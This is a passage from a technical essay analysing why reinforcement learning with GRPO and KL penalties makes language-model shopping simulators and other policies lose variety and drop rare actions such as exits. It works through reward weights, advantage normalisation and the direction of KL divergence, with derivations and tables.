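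| Exact-match reward, no partial credit | 27.41 | 27.46 | 12.11 |
| No SFT | 4.63 | 36.56 | 21.92 |
| No format reward | 2.87 | 3.19 | 5.04 |
| Always exit (calculated) | 27.25 | 27.25 | 11.67 |

Zhang and colleagues report that when they removed either the factor of 1,000 or the partial credit, the model drifted towards exits and rarely tried anything else. Their figures for these two runs are almost identical to those of a policy that always exits, if F1 weights each action type by its frequency. Exact match barely reflects the collapse, and it is slightly higher in the run without the factor than for the full method.

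That last figure must contain an error, because exact match (27.83%) exceeds type accuracy (27.20%), and an action can't match exactly unless its type is right. The *Shop-R1* project page (2026) repeats both numbers and lists the code and data as under legal review. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that the model nearly always left.

The run with an exact-match reward ended where the break-even calculation predicts, but another run with an exact-match reward after SFT, reported in the main comparison, did not. In that run, the model found slightly fewer exits than after SFT alone. The paper does not explain why the two runs ended so differently.

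The run without the factor of 1,000 is harder to explain. If the researchers set the factor to 1, always clicking still gets a reward of at least 0.68 per step, compared with 0.58 for always exiting, so always exiting was not the best constant policy. Under GRPO, the factor can also matter only when at least one attempt in a group gets a name or query right. After SFT, the model already recognised half of the exits but clicked at only 9% of the steps where people clicked, which may have contributed to the excess exits. The outcome could also be due to chance, as the table gives a single result for each version.

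The effect of the full *Shop-R1* reward depends heavily on whether the model has first been through SFT. Without SFT, the untrained model predicted none of the 512 exits. After training with the reward, it chose the right type of action in 687 test examples and matched 87 exactly. Every correct exit is an exact match, so it found at most 87 exits (17%), and at least 600 of the 687 were clicks or queries. When the same reward was applied after SFT, the model found 82% of exits.

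Training from scratch with an exact-match reward gave an even clearer mismatch between the behaviour that would have been rewarded and the behaviour the model learned. Always exiting would have received the reward in 27.25% of test examples, but the model reached an exact match in only 1.01%, because it had almost no exits to reinforce.

The *Shop-R1* reward might not help a simulator trained on data in which exits are rare. At the action frequencies in *OPeRA*, a policy that always clicks would earn at least 40 times as much reward as one that always exits, excluding the format reward that both earn. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on *OPeRA*, exact match rose from 20.23% after SFT to 38.44% after reward training. But their version of the data contained only typing, clicking and scrolling, so the experiment couldn't show how the reward affects exits.

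## Why would a perfect reward maximiser drop real but less likely actions?

On a page where most people click and a few leave, the policy with the highest expected reward would click every time, even with unlimited data and an error-free reward. Real training often stops short of this optimum, for instance because the model never tries an action that would be rewarded. But the reward still favours always choosing the most common action, and this causes part of the lost variety in language models.

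### Guessing well and matching frequencies

Take one situation, and let $p(a)$ be the share of people who respond to it with action $a$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, it matches a randomly chosen person's action with probability

$$R(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a)$$

Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from action $b$ to action $a$ changes the expected reward by $\varepsilon\,(p(a)-p(b))$. The change is positive whenever $a$ is more common than $b$, however much probability has already moved. The best policy therefore gives all its probability to the most common action.

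SFT maximises the log-likelihood instead:

$$L(\pi)=\sum_a p(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Here the same move changes the total by about $\varepsilon\,\big(p(a)/\pi(a)-p(b)/\pi(b)\big)$. The second term grows as $\pi(b)$ shrinks, so taking probability from an action subtracts more from the total as that action becomes rarer. No move raises the total once $p(a)/\pi(a)$ is the same for every action. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that happens only when $\pi(a)=p(a)$ for every action.

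The shares of clicks, typing and exits in *OPeRA* show the difference:

| Policy | Click | Type | Exit | Expected match | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human frequencies | 86.3% | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0.756 | −0.48 |
| Nearly always clicks | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.847 | −0.65 |
| Always clicks | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.863 | −∞ |

A policy that reproduces human frequencies earns about 12% less reward than it could. Log-likelihood ranks the three policies in the opposite order.

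A model earns an exact-match reward only by getting the complete action right, such as a click on a particular link. Leaving the page can therefore be the best choice even when most people click, if their clicks are spread over many links.

### The likeliest action changes from page to page

The table treats every page alike, but a policy can respond to what is on the page. The best policy takes the most likely action in each situation, which is sometimes to leave. Suppose that 36 of 1,000 recorded steps are exits, and that 30 of these occur among 50 steps where a search has found nothing. A perfect maximiser would leave at all 50, which is more often than people do. It would find 30 of the 36 exits, a recall of 83%, but miss the 20 steps where customers tried again after a failed search and the 6 where they left unexpectedly.

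The argument therefore explains why variety disappears within a situation. It explains a recall of zero only if leaving is not the most likely action in any situation. In *Customer-R1*, the prompts contained at least some information about when people leave. The model trained with SFT and then reward had a macro-F1 of 78.5%. Even if it was perfect on clicks and typing, its F1 for exits must have been at least 0.355.

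The reward weights could account for the missing exits if training maximised the raw reward, but GRPO's rescaling can cancel the weights. With weights, the best action is the one with the largest product of weight and probability. Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct exit and 1,000 for most correct clicks, so a maximiser of the raw reward would exit only if exiting were over 1,000 times as likely as the likeliest of those clicks. Only one action is correct at each recorded step, so all the successes in a GRPO group have the same weight, which the rescaling cancels if every rollout is well formed. The rescaling also means that GRPO does not exactly maximise expected reward, so the derivation describes what the reward favours more accurately than what GRPO does.

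### A correct reward can still remove variety

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the same reasoning to whole texts. If one text has a higher reward than any other, the policy with the highest expected reward generates that text every time. If several texts tie for the highest reward, it generates only those.

They distinguish this from poor exploration and from a badly chosen reward. Trying every possible text equally often would not change the optimum. A reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not change it either, because people can agree on which story is best without wanting to read the same story every time.

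Korbak and colleagues consider the objection that in translation or summarisation people may want only the single best output. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. The objection has little force for a shopping simulator, because its designers want to know how often each action occurs.

### What a KL penalty changes

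Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as in the GRPO formula. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Its optimum follows from defining a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(a)=\beta\log\pi^*(a)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

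$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes $Z$:

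$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose two actions are equally likely under the reference policy, they earn 0.6 and 0.4 on average, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is $e^{0.2/0.05}=e^4\approx 54.6$, so the better action gets about 98% of the probability. Without the penalty, it would get all the probability.

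The effect on a simulator can be just as strong. Suppose that the reference policy already matches the *OPeRA* frequencies and that each type of action earns its share of human actions:

| $\beta$ | Click | Type | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 86.3% | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 0.26% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 3 in 100 million | 3 in a billion |

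Even at $\beta=1$ the optimum halves the number of exits. (These values are not comparable with the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, because GRPO rescales the rewards.)

The formula gives every action a probability above zero if the reference policy does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. For example, a simulator that leaves three times in a billion steps would almost certainly show no exits in a test of 902 steps.

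Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety, but they acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on how to set $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and show how much the result depends on $\beta$. At 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the original model. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness has the same problem, since small differences in reward still become exponential differences in probability.

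### When the reference policy hardly ever leaves

The penalty can also preserve a gap that was there before training. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate when two outputs end up equally likely:

$$r(b)-r(a)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\big)$$

In their example, the two best outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the lower-reward output is about 6.7 times as likely as the other under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the optimum will switch to the higher-reward output when $\beta$ falls below about 0.132. In their simulation, the switch happened between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

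The same formula applies to a page where 60% of people leave and 40% click the same button. If the reference policy leaves this page in only 0.01% of visits and otherwise clicks the button, the optimum at $\beta=0.05$ leaves in about 0.5% of visits. It would leave more often than it clicks only if $\beta$ were below about 0.022. A strong enough penalty can therefore produce almost no exits even where leaving has the highest expected reward, which would not happen without a penalty. SFT also helps at the optimum if the reference policy is the model after SFT, because that model is more likely to leave.

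Lowering $\beta$ can therefore restore a neglected action on pages where that action is the most likely, but it removes less likely actions everywhere else.

### Forward and reverse KL

Another common explanation for lost variety is the direction of the KL divergence. For a target distribution $q$ and a policy $\pi$, the two directions are

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}\qquad\text{(forward)}$$

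$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\qquad\text{(reverse)}$$

Forward KL averages over the actions in the target. If the policy stops taking one of them, $\pi(a)$ approaches zero and the divergence grows without limit. Reverse KL averages over the actions of the policy, so an action that the policy never takes contributes nothing, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, points out. With the *OPeRA* frequencies as the target, the values are:

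| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Human frequencies | 0 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 98% click, 1% type, 1% exit | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Always clicks | ∞ | 0.15 |

SFT trains a model by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded data. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that this also minimises forward KL to the data, because forward KL equals the negative log-likelihood minus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. By the paper's formula, forward KL is at least 0.17 if the policy leaves in 0.01% of steps instead of the 3.6% in the data. It becomes infinite only if the policy gives a recorded action a probability of exactly zero, so SFT discourages a model from dropping rare actions but still allows them to become very rare.

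The derivation of $\pi^*$ showed that reward training with the usual penalty minimises reverse KL to $\pi^*$. Researchers often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning that minimising it fits one peak of the target and misses the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety under GRPO to this tendency.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the description comes from cases where the model is too simple to fit the target. If a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts it on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. If a policy can assign any probability to each action, both divergences reach their minimum of zero when the policy equals the target $\pi^*$, as the first row of the table shows. The resulting policy therefore has one peak only if $\pi^*$ does.

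The bound that *TMPO* offers in favour of forward KL also holds for reverse KL, though the paper claims that reward maximisation with reverse KL cannot guarantee it. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence in either direction is below $\delta$, every probability is within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of the target. A policy with a small enough reverse KL to a varied target must therefore be varied too.

"Mode seeking" is also an incomplete explanation because variety can disappear without a KL term. The plain match reward has no such term, and its optimum is a single action. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards less variety to expected reward itself, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure.

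Lambert describes another exception to the usual intuition, in which reinforcement learning can preserve a model's earlier skills better than SFT does, even though SFT's forward KL covers every peak. A pretrained model already has many peaks. SFT can draw probability away from them to cover the new examples, while reinforcement learning can shift one peak and leave the others alone.

### Reversing the penalty

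These arguments involve two divergences, one from the reference policy, which the designers choose as a penalty, and one from $\pi^*$, which training minimises as a result. Reversing the penalty does not simply reverse the other divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that a forward-KL penalty leads to a different optimum,

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\Lambda-r(a)}$$

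where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that, in general, training with this penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL to any fixed target.

They conclude that variety depends mainly on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference policy, and less on the direction of the penalty. Their own formula suggests that direction can matter a good deal for an action with a lower reward. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the second action's probability is:

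| $\beta$ | Usual (reverse-KL) penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 11% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{-87}$ | 0.25% |

Both optima favour the better action, but only one would still produce the other action in a few thousand samples. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), gives more weight to the type of penalty, which it lists among the factors that determine the target. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to prevent the loss of diversity.

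GX-Chen and colleagues, citing work by Tang and Munos, note that some implementations of GRPO may have accidentally estimated the forward penalty instead of the reverse one. If so, an explanation that relies on the reverse penalty might not describe what those implementations computed.

### Several correct answers with the same reward

In mathematics and programming, a correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Any two correct answers then have the same exponential term, which cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

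Suppose the reference policy gives one correct solution 45% of the time, another 5% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy's probabilities for the two correct solutions approach 90% and 10%. Both solutions become twice as likely, so the 9:1 ratio between them stays the same.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the *filtered model* because it is the base model with its wrong answers removed. Reward alone does not favour it, because a policy that always gives the same correct solution earns 1, as does one that uses every correct solution. A small KL penalty makes the filtered model the best choice because it is the closest to the base model of all the policies that are always right.

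GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 with equal probability. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the training runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

This result confirms that variety disappears, but it only loosely fits the theory. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that produces only 1s has lost that ratio, unless the base model almost never produced a 2, and a run that produces only 2s has shifted towards the less likely number. Something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

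### A target that the model cannot represent

Dymetman argues that a small $\beta$ reduces variety when no setting of the model's parameters produces the filtered model. Writing one correct answer is easy, since the model only has to make each next token of that answer very likely. Writing every correct answer in the right proportions, and no wrong ones, can require connections between distant tokens that the model cannot express. Training then has to trade correctness against variety, and a small $\beta$ favours correctness.

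In an example of this compromise, there are five possible outputs, and the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy stays close to these proportions but is right only 93% of the time. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the third output 88% of its probability. The probabilities that Dymetman lists imply that the second candidate scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because the five-point gain in accuracy then outweighs the loss of most of the variety.

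Dymetman also trained a miniature language model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. An output is correct if its first and last tokens are equal, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible outputs. The base model produces a correct output about 35% of the time. The trained policy can use only the previous token to choose the next one, so it cannot use the first token to choose the last.

| $\beta$ | Most likely outputs after training |
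|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model would give about 49% of its probability to the six correct outputs other than 000, 111 and 222. Dymetman points out that other policies of the same restricted kind are much closer to the filtered model. But the one that minimises forward KL to the filtered model is right only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model, so its variety comes with much lower accuracy.

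The model's limits explain only part of the collapse. For a given middle token, this policy chooses the last token in the same way whatever the first token was. To be right every time, it can use each middle token with only one first token, which reduces its outputs from nine to at most three.

The objective does not explain the drop from three sequences to one. A policy can start with any token and then repeat it, producing 000, 111 and 222 without ever being wrong. Sharing probability among these three in the base model's proportions earns the same reward as producing 000 alone and keeps the policy closer to the base model. The objective therefore ranks the shared policy higher for every positive $\beta$, so training must have failed to find the best policy available.

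Dymetman found a similar failure in a larger policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training still collapsed when $\beta$ was small, because early pressure towards correct answers drove the policy to a few outputs before it could spread out. Starting from a solution found with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem. Dymetman presents the link between small $\beta$ and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, which seems right because the results of both experiments depend on the path training took.

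### Choosing what to aim at

Korbak and colleagues propose separating the choice of a target distribution from the attempt to reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues locate the main fault in the target, while Dymetman locates it in the attempt. They all use the same formula for the optimum and agree that expected reward alone gives no reason to keep several good outputs.

They disagree partly because they judge the same optimum by different standards. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward output to be likely, so they count a 9:1 ratio between two correct solutions as a failure. Dymetman's ideal is a policy that keeps that ratio and drops the wrong answers.

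The designers of a simulated shopper want it to take each action as often as people do. An objective that targets the distribution directly can express that goal, but a match reward cannot. Making every plausible action equally likely would produce far too many exits, and keeping the base model's proportions could leave exits too rare. If 70% of people on a page click the same button and 30% leave, the average match reward is 0.7 for clicking and 0.3 for leaving, so without a penalty, clicking every time earns the most reward.

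## Why does training miss rare actions that the reward would pay for?

GRPO can only reinforce actions that the model tries. If a model leaves a shop in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no exit. The model learns nothing about leaving from those groups, even on a page where leaving would earn the most reward, and training may end before exits become common. A larger reward for rare actions does not necessarily help, because standard GRPO usually cancels out the increase.

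### Actions that the policy rarely tries

If the policy chooses an action with probability $\pi$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains that action at least once with probability $1-(1-\pi)^G$:

| Probability of the action | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

If leaving is the only correct action at some step, a group of rollouts gives no signal when none of them leaves or all of them do. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) calculates the probability of such a group as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group.

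At most 168 of the 208 exits in *OPeRA* are outside the test set, so two passes over the data include at most 336 groups in which leaving is correct. With eight rollouts per group, a policy that leaves 1% of the time would produce a correct exit in about 26 of those groups, while one that leaves 0.01% of the time would probably produce none.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, saw a milder form of this problem in mathematics. Accuracy improved slowly when they started GRPO from the last SFT checkpoint, which they attribute to the narrow range of solutions that the checkpoint produced.

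### Frequent steps outweigh rare ones

Outside the test set, recorded clicks outnumber recorded exits by about 25 to 1. Until a policy learns when to exit, most of its exits will therefore occur at steps where the person clicked. GRPO gives such an exit a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group names the right button.

The next table estimates the total effect of one pass over the data for a policy that has a 1% chance of leaving on every page. It assumes eight well-formed rollouts per step and no penalty for wrong clicks, and it excludes the steps where people typed. The untrained model in *Customer-R1* got 7.3% of actions exactly right, and the reward-only model named the right element in about 28% of recorded clicks.

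| Steps | Exits tried | Sum of their advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 168 steps where the person left | 13 | +35 |
| 4,265 steps where the person clicked, 7.3% of clicks right | 341 | −60 |
| 4,265 steps where the person clicked, 28% of clicks right | 341 | −190 |

Each correct exit gets a large positive advantage, but correct exits are so rare that the total advantage for exiting is negative. As the model gets better at clicking, training discourages exiting more strongly.

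The model uses the same parameters on every page, so an update that discourages leaving on a product page can also discourage leaving after a failed search. How far this pressure spreads depends on what the model can distinguish. If it recognises failed searches, it can learn to leave after them and stay on other pages. The arithmetic cannot show how much an update on one page affects behaviour on another, and no rigorous theory of such interference exists for large models.

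*F-GRPO* (2026) provides some evidence that the probability of unlikely correct solutions after training depends partly on the training rule. The researchers used tasks with many correct solutions and, for each of 97 prompts, picked the five that the base model was least likely to write. With groups of eight, training with a modified form of GRPO gave these solutions a higher total probability than ordinary GRPO did on 89 of the prompts. This comparison does not show whether ordinary GRPO made them less likely than they were before training.

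### Why a larger weight may change nothing

Designers could try to compensate by paying more for rare actions. Let $w$ be the reward for a correct action, let wrong actions earn nothing, and let $\hat p$ be the share of correct rollouts in a group. The group's mean reward is $w\hat p$, and its standard deviation is $w\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. The advantage of a correct rollout is therefore

$$A^+=\frac{w-w\hat p}{w\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}$$

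The weight cancels out of the advantage. If one rollout in eight is correct ($\hat p = 1/8$), its advantage is $\sqrt 7\approx 2.65$ whether the weight is 1 or 2,000, and each wrong rollout's advantage is $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}\approx -0.38$.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves both formulas for a reward of 1. *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample standard deviation, which would lower 2.65 to 2.47 but cancels the weight in the same way.

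The advantage formula in *Customer-R1* includes this division, so the weight of 2,000 for typed text probably gave correct typing no more influence than a weight of 1 would have, and the low weight for exits probably did little harm. This is an inference from the paper's formulas, not a reported result.

The cancellation is exact only if a group contains just two different rewards and the small constant in the denominator is negligible. Malformed output or a penalty for wrong clicks can add a third reward. The next table assumes that well-formed output earns 1 in addition to the reward for the action:

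| Group of eight | Correct rollout, weight 1 | Correct rollout, weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1 correct, 6 wrong, 1 malformed | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| 1 correct click, 6 wrong clicks with a penalty of 1, 1 wrong exit | 2.33 | 2.65 |

In the last group, the weight of the correct click also changes the sign of the wrong exit's advantage, which is +0.90 with a weight of 1 and −0.38 with a weight of 1,000. Clicks on reviews and search buttons had a weight of 1, so at those steps the penalty in the run that began from SFT could reinforce wrong exits.

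Partial credit also prevents exact cancellation. In Zhang and colleagues' *Shop-R1* reward, a click on the wrong element earns more than a wrong exit. Suppose a group contains one correct click, four wrong clicks and three exits. With the factor of 1,000 for the right name, the wrong clicks and the exits both have advantages of about −0.38, so the partial credit hardly matters. With a factor of 1, the wrong clicks have +0.13 and the exits −0.94. On this calculation, removing the factor should have discouraged exits, yet the model trained without it almost always exited, so the cancellation does not explain that run.

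The weights regain their full effect if the designers leave out the division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, the advantage of the correct rollout is then 0.875 for a weight of 1 and 1,750 for a weight of 2,000. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this variant Dr. GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with a reward of 1, Dr. GRPO shrinks the advantage of a single success by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

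Other researchers have found the same loss of information about reward size. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a model recommends items, and the reward is the share of people who named an item. If one rollout in a group names an item that one person in 40 chose, it gets the same advantage as if all 40 had chosen it. One training run with this reward became unstable, but another that also controlled the length of the recommended lists did not. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts per group, the division keeps only which of the two scored higher.

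*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the reward for success by a factor that is larger on prompts that are hard for the model. That factor is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the division would cancel it too. The paper's alternative, a weaker KL penalty on hard prompts, does not depend on the size of the reward.

### Rare successes still have less influence

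The division does favour rare successes in one respect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that with very large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO maximises an arcsine function of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

A prompt on which the policy rarely succeeds still has less influence overall. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) finds that the total advantage of the correct rollouts in a group is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. This total falls as successes become rare, because the larger advantage of each success does not make up for there being fewer successes.

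Small groups widen the gap in influence between steps where the policy often succeeds and steps where it rarely does. With very large groups, a step where the policy is right 28% of the time has about 4.5 times as much influence as one where it is right 1% of the time. With groups of eight, the ratio is about 15.5, because most groups at the harder step contain no success. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the ratio would be about 20, so in small groups the division helps rare successes only a little.

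The same calculation shows roughly how slowly a neglected action recovers. Suppose that 60% of people leave a page and 40% click the same button. The reward favours leaving, so on average GRPO moves the policy towards leaving, however rarely it leaves now. But with groups of eight, the push is about 18 times weaker for a policy that leaves 1% of the time than for one that leaves half the time, and about 1,750 times weaker for one that leaves 0.01% of the time. A training run of ordinary length could end before that last policy had noticeably changed.

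### How a small lead grows

Training can also drop an action that earns exactly as much as the one it keeps. Dang and colleagues analysed a policy that chooses among several good actions, which each earn 1, and one bad action, which earns 0. Each action has its own adjustable score, and the policy converts the scores into probabilities. They state that without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, training with either GRPO or REINFORCE always ends with nearly all the probability on a single good action. REINFORCE is a simpler method than GRPO that adjusts the probability of each sampled action in proportion to its reward.

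Under GRPO, the lead grows because a correct action that appears more often in a group collects more of the positive advantages. Take two correct actions, A and B, and suppose that A accounts for 60% of the correct rollouts. Each group of eight contains seven correct rollouts and one wrong one, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.38. On average, 4.2 of the seven are A and 2.8 are B, so the score of A rises faster. With a step size of 0.1, the average path is:

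| Mixed groups so far | Share of A among correct actions | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 113 | 90% | 10% |
| 193 | 99% | 1% |
| 263 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In a real run, the lead would also fluctuate, because some groups happen to contain more of B. If both actions started at 50%, chance would decide which one survived.

This collapse depends on wrong rollouts, because a group with only correct rollouts doesn't change the policy. As the bad action disappears, groups with both correct and wrong rollouts become rarer, and the collapse slows down. The theorem therefore describes where training ends up, but not how long it takes to get there.

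REINFORCE keeps changing the policy even when every action earns a reward of 1. Suppose A and B each start at 50% and the step size is 0.5. If the policy samples A, the update raises A's probability to 62%. A second A raises it to 71%, a third to 76% and a fourth to 80%. Because each A makes the next one more likely, the chance that the first four samples are all the same action is 34%, compared with 12.5% if the probabilities had stayed at 50%. Sampling B after four As would cause a bigger change, lowering A's probability from 80% to 65%. On average, these updates favour neither action, but over time they tend to move the policy away from an even split.

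Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a more general version of this last point. *Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Even if the average update is zero, random sampling lowers the expected entropy, as long as entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of each update. For a policy with two actions, this condition holds only while the more likely action has less than about 82% of the probability.

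As their theory predicts, entropy also fell markedly when they gave every output a reward of −1. One might expect it to rise in this case, because training penalised likely outputs most often. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that reduce noise in the updates, such as subtracting the group's mean reward, slowed the loss of entropy.

However, noise alone does not make a collapse permanent, and the proof by Dang and colleagues has a gap on this point. If $u$ is the amount by which the leading action gains on a rival in one update, the proof requires an upper limit on the average of $e^{-u}$, but they derive a lower limit on the average of $e^{u}$. With two good actions and no bad one, the difference between their scores under REINFORCE changes in steps of limited size that average zero, so it cannot move off in one direction for good. The policy spends more and more of its time choosing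 one action almost exclusively, but it can still switch to the other. The claim is better supported for GRPO, where mixed groups favour the leading action on average.

Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good actions keep the proportions they had at the start. This matches the optimum for equal rewards, but training does not always reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues observed a collapse despite a KL penalty when they asked a model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and self-reinforcement is a plausible cause.

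### Which updates reduce variety

An update can either widen or narrow a policy, depending on how likely the sampled action already was. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive a rule for a single token. If the policy gives token $k$ the probability $p_k$, and training raises that token's score by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ changes by about

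$$\Delta H\approx-\varepsilon\,p_k\,(H+\log p_k)$$

Rewarding a token therefore lowers entropy if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises entropy if its probability is below that. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

A GRPO update also changes the scores of tokens that the policy did not sample. A second formula accounts for this by comparing $p_k(H+\log p_k)$ with its average over all tokens. If each type of action is a single token, both formulas give the same directions for a policy that matches the action frequencies in *OPeRA*. For that policy, the threshold $e^{-H}$ is about 62%.

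| Sampled action | Probability | Change in entropy after a reward | Change after an equal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 86.3% | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Type text | 10.2% | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| Exit | 3.6% | +0.33 | −0.33 |

The values come from the GRPO formula, per unit of step size. Rewarding one exit raises entropy about five times as much as rewarding one click lowers it, but the policy clicks 24 times as often as it exits. If success did not depend on the policy's choice of action, these effects would cancel on average. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the ones that tend to succeed, as they do in a dataset made up mostly of clicks. Failed attempts at rare actions lower entropy further.

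Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. For correct answers, entropy rose uncontrollably when they ignored the updates that should lower it under the rule, and kept falling when they ignored the updates that should raise it. For wrong answers, the results were reversed. This is good evidence for the rule because the researchers changed which updates took effect instead of only observing a correlation. They acknowledge that the rule treats each token separately, although real updates change parameters that many tokens share.

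GRPO's clipping can also hold back rare actions. If clipping limits the growth of a token's probability to 20% of its starting value, a token at 1% gets no further push from those rollouts after reaching 1.2%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. Clipping has no effect if the model makes only one update per batch of rollouts.

In one set of experiments, the model ended up always solving or always failing more of the problems under ordinary GRPO than under a variant designed to keep entropy higher. Rollouts in a group for such a problem usually all get the same reward, which gives GRPO no difference to learn from, so a loss of variety can also reduce what the model learns from later training.

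### Variety can keep falling after accuracy is perfect

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the task of finding a path between two points in a network, which can have many correct answers. Their main network had 100 points, with a 15% chance of a direct link from one point to another. They first trained a small, one-layer language model on ten random paths for each pair of points in the training set. They then trained it with a basic policy-gradient method that gave a reward of 1 for any valid path and 0 otherwise.

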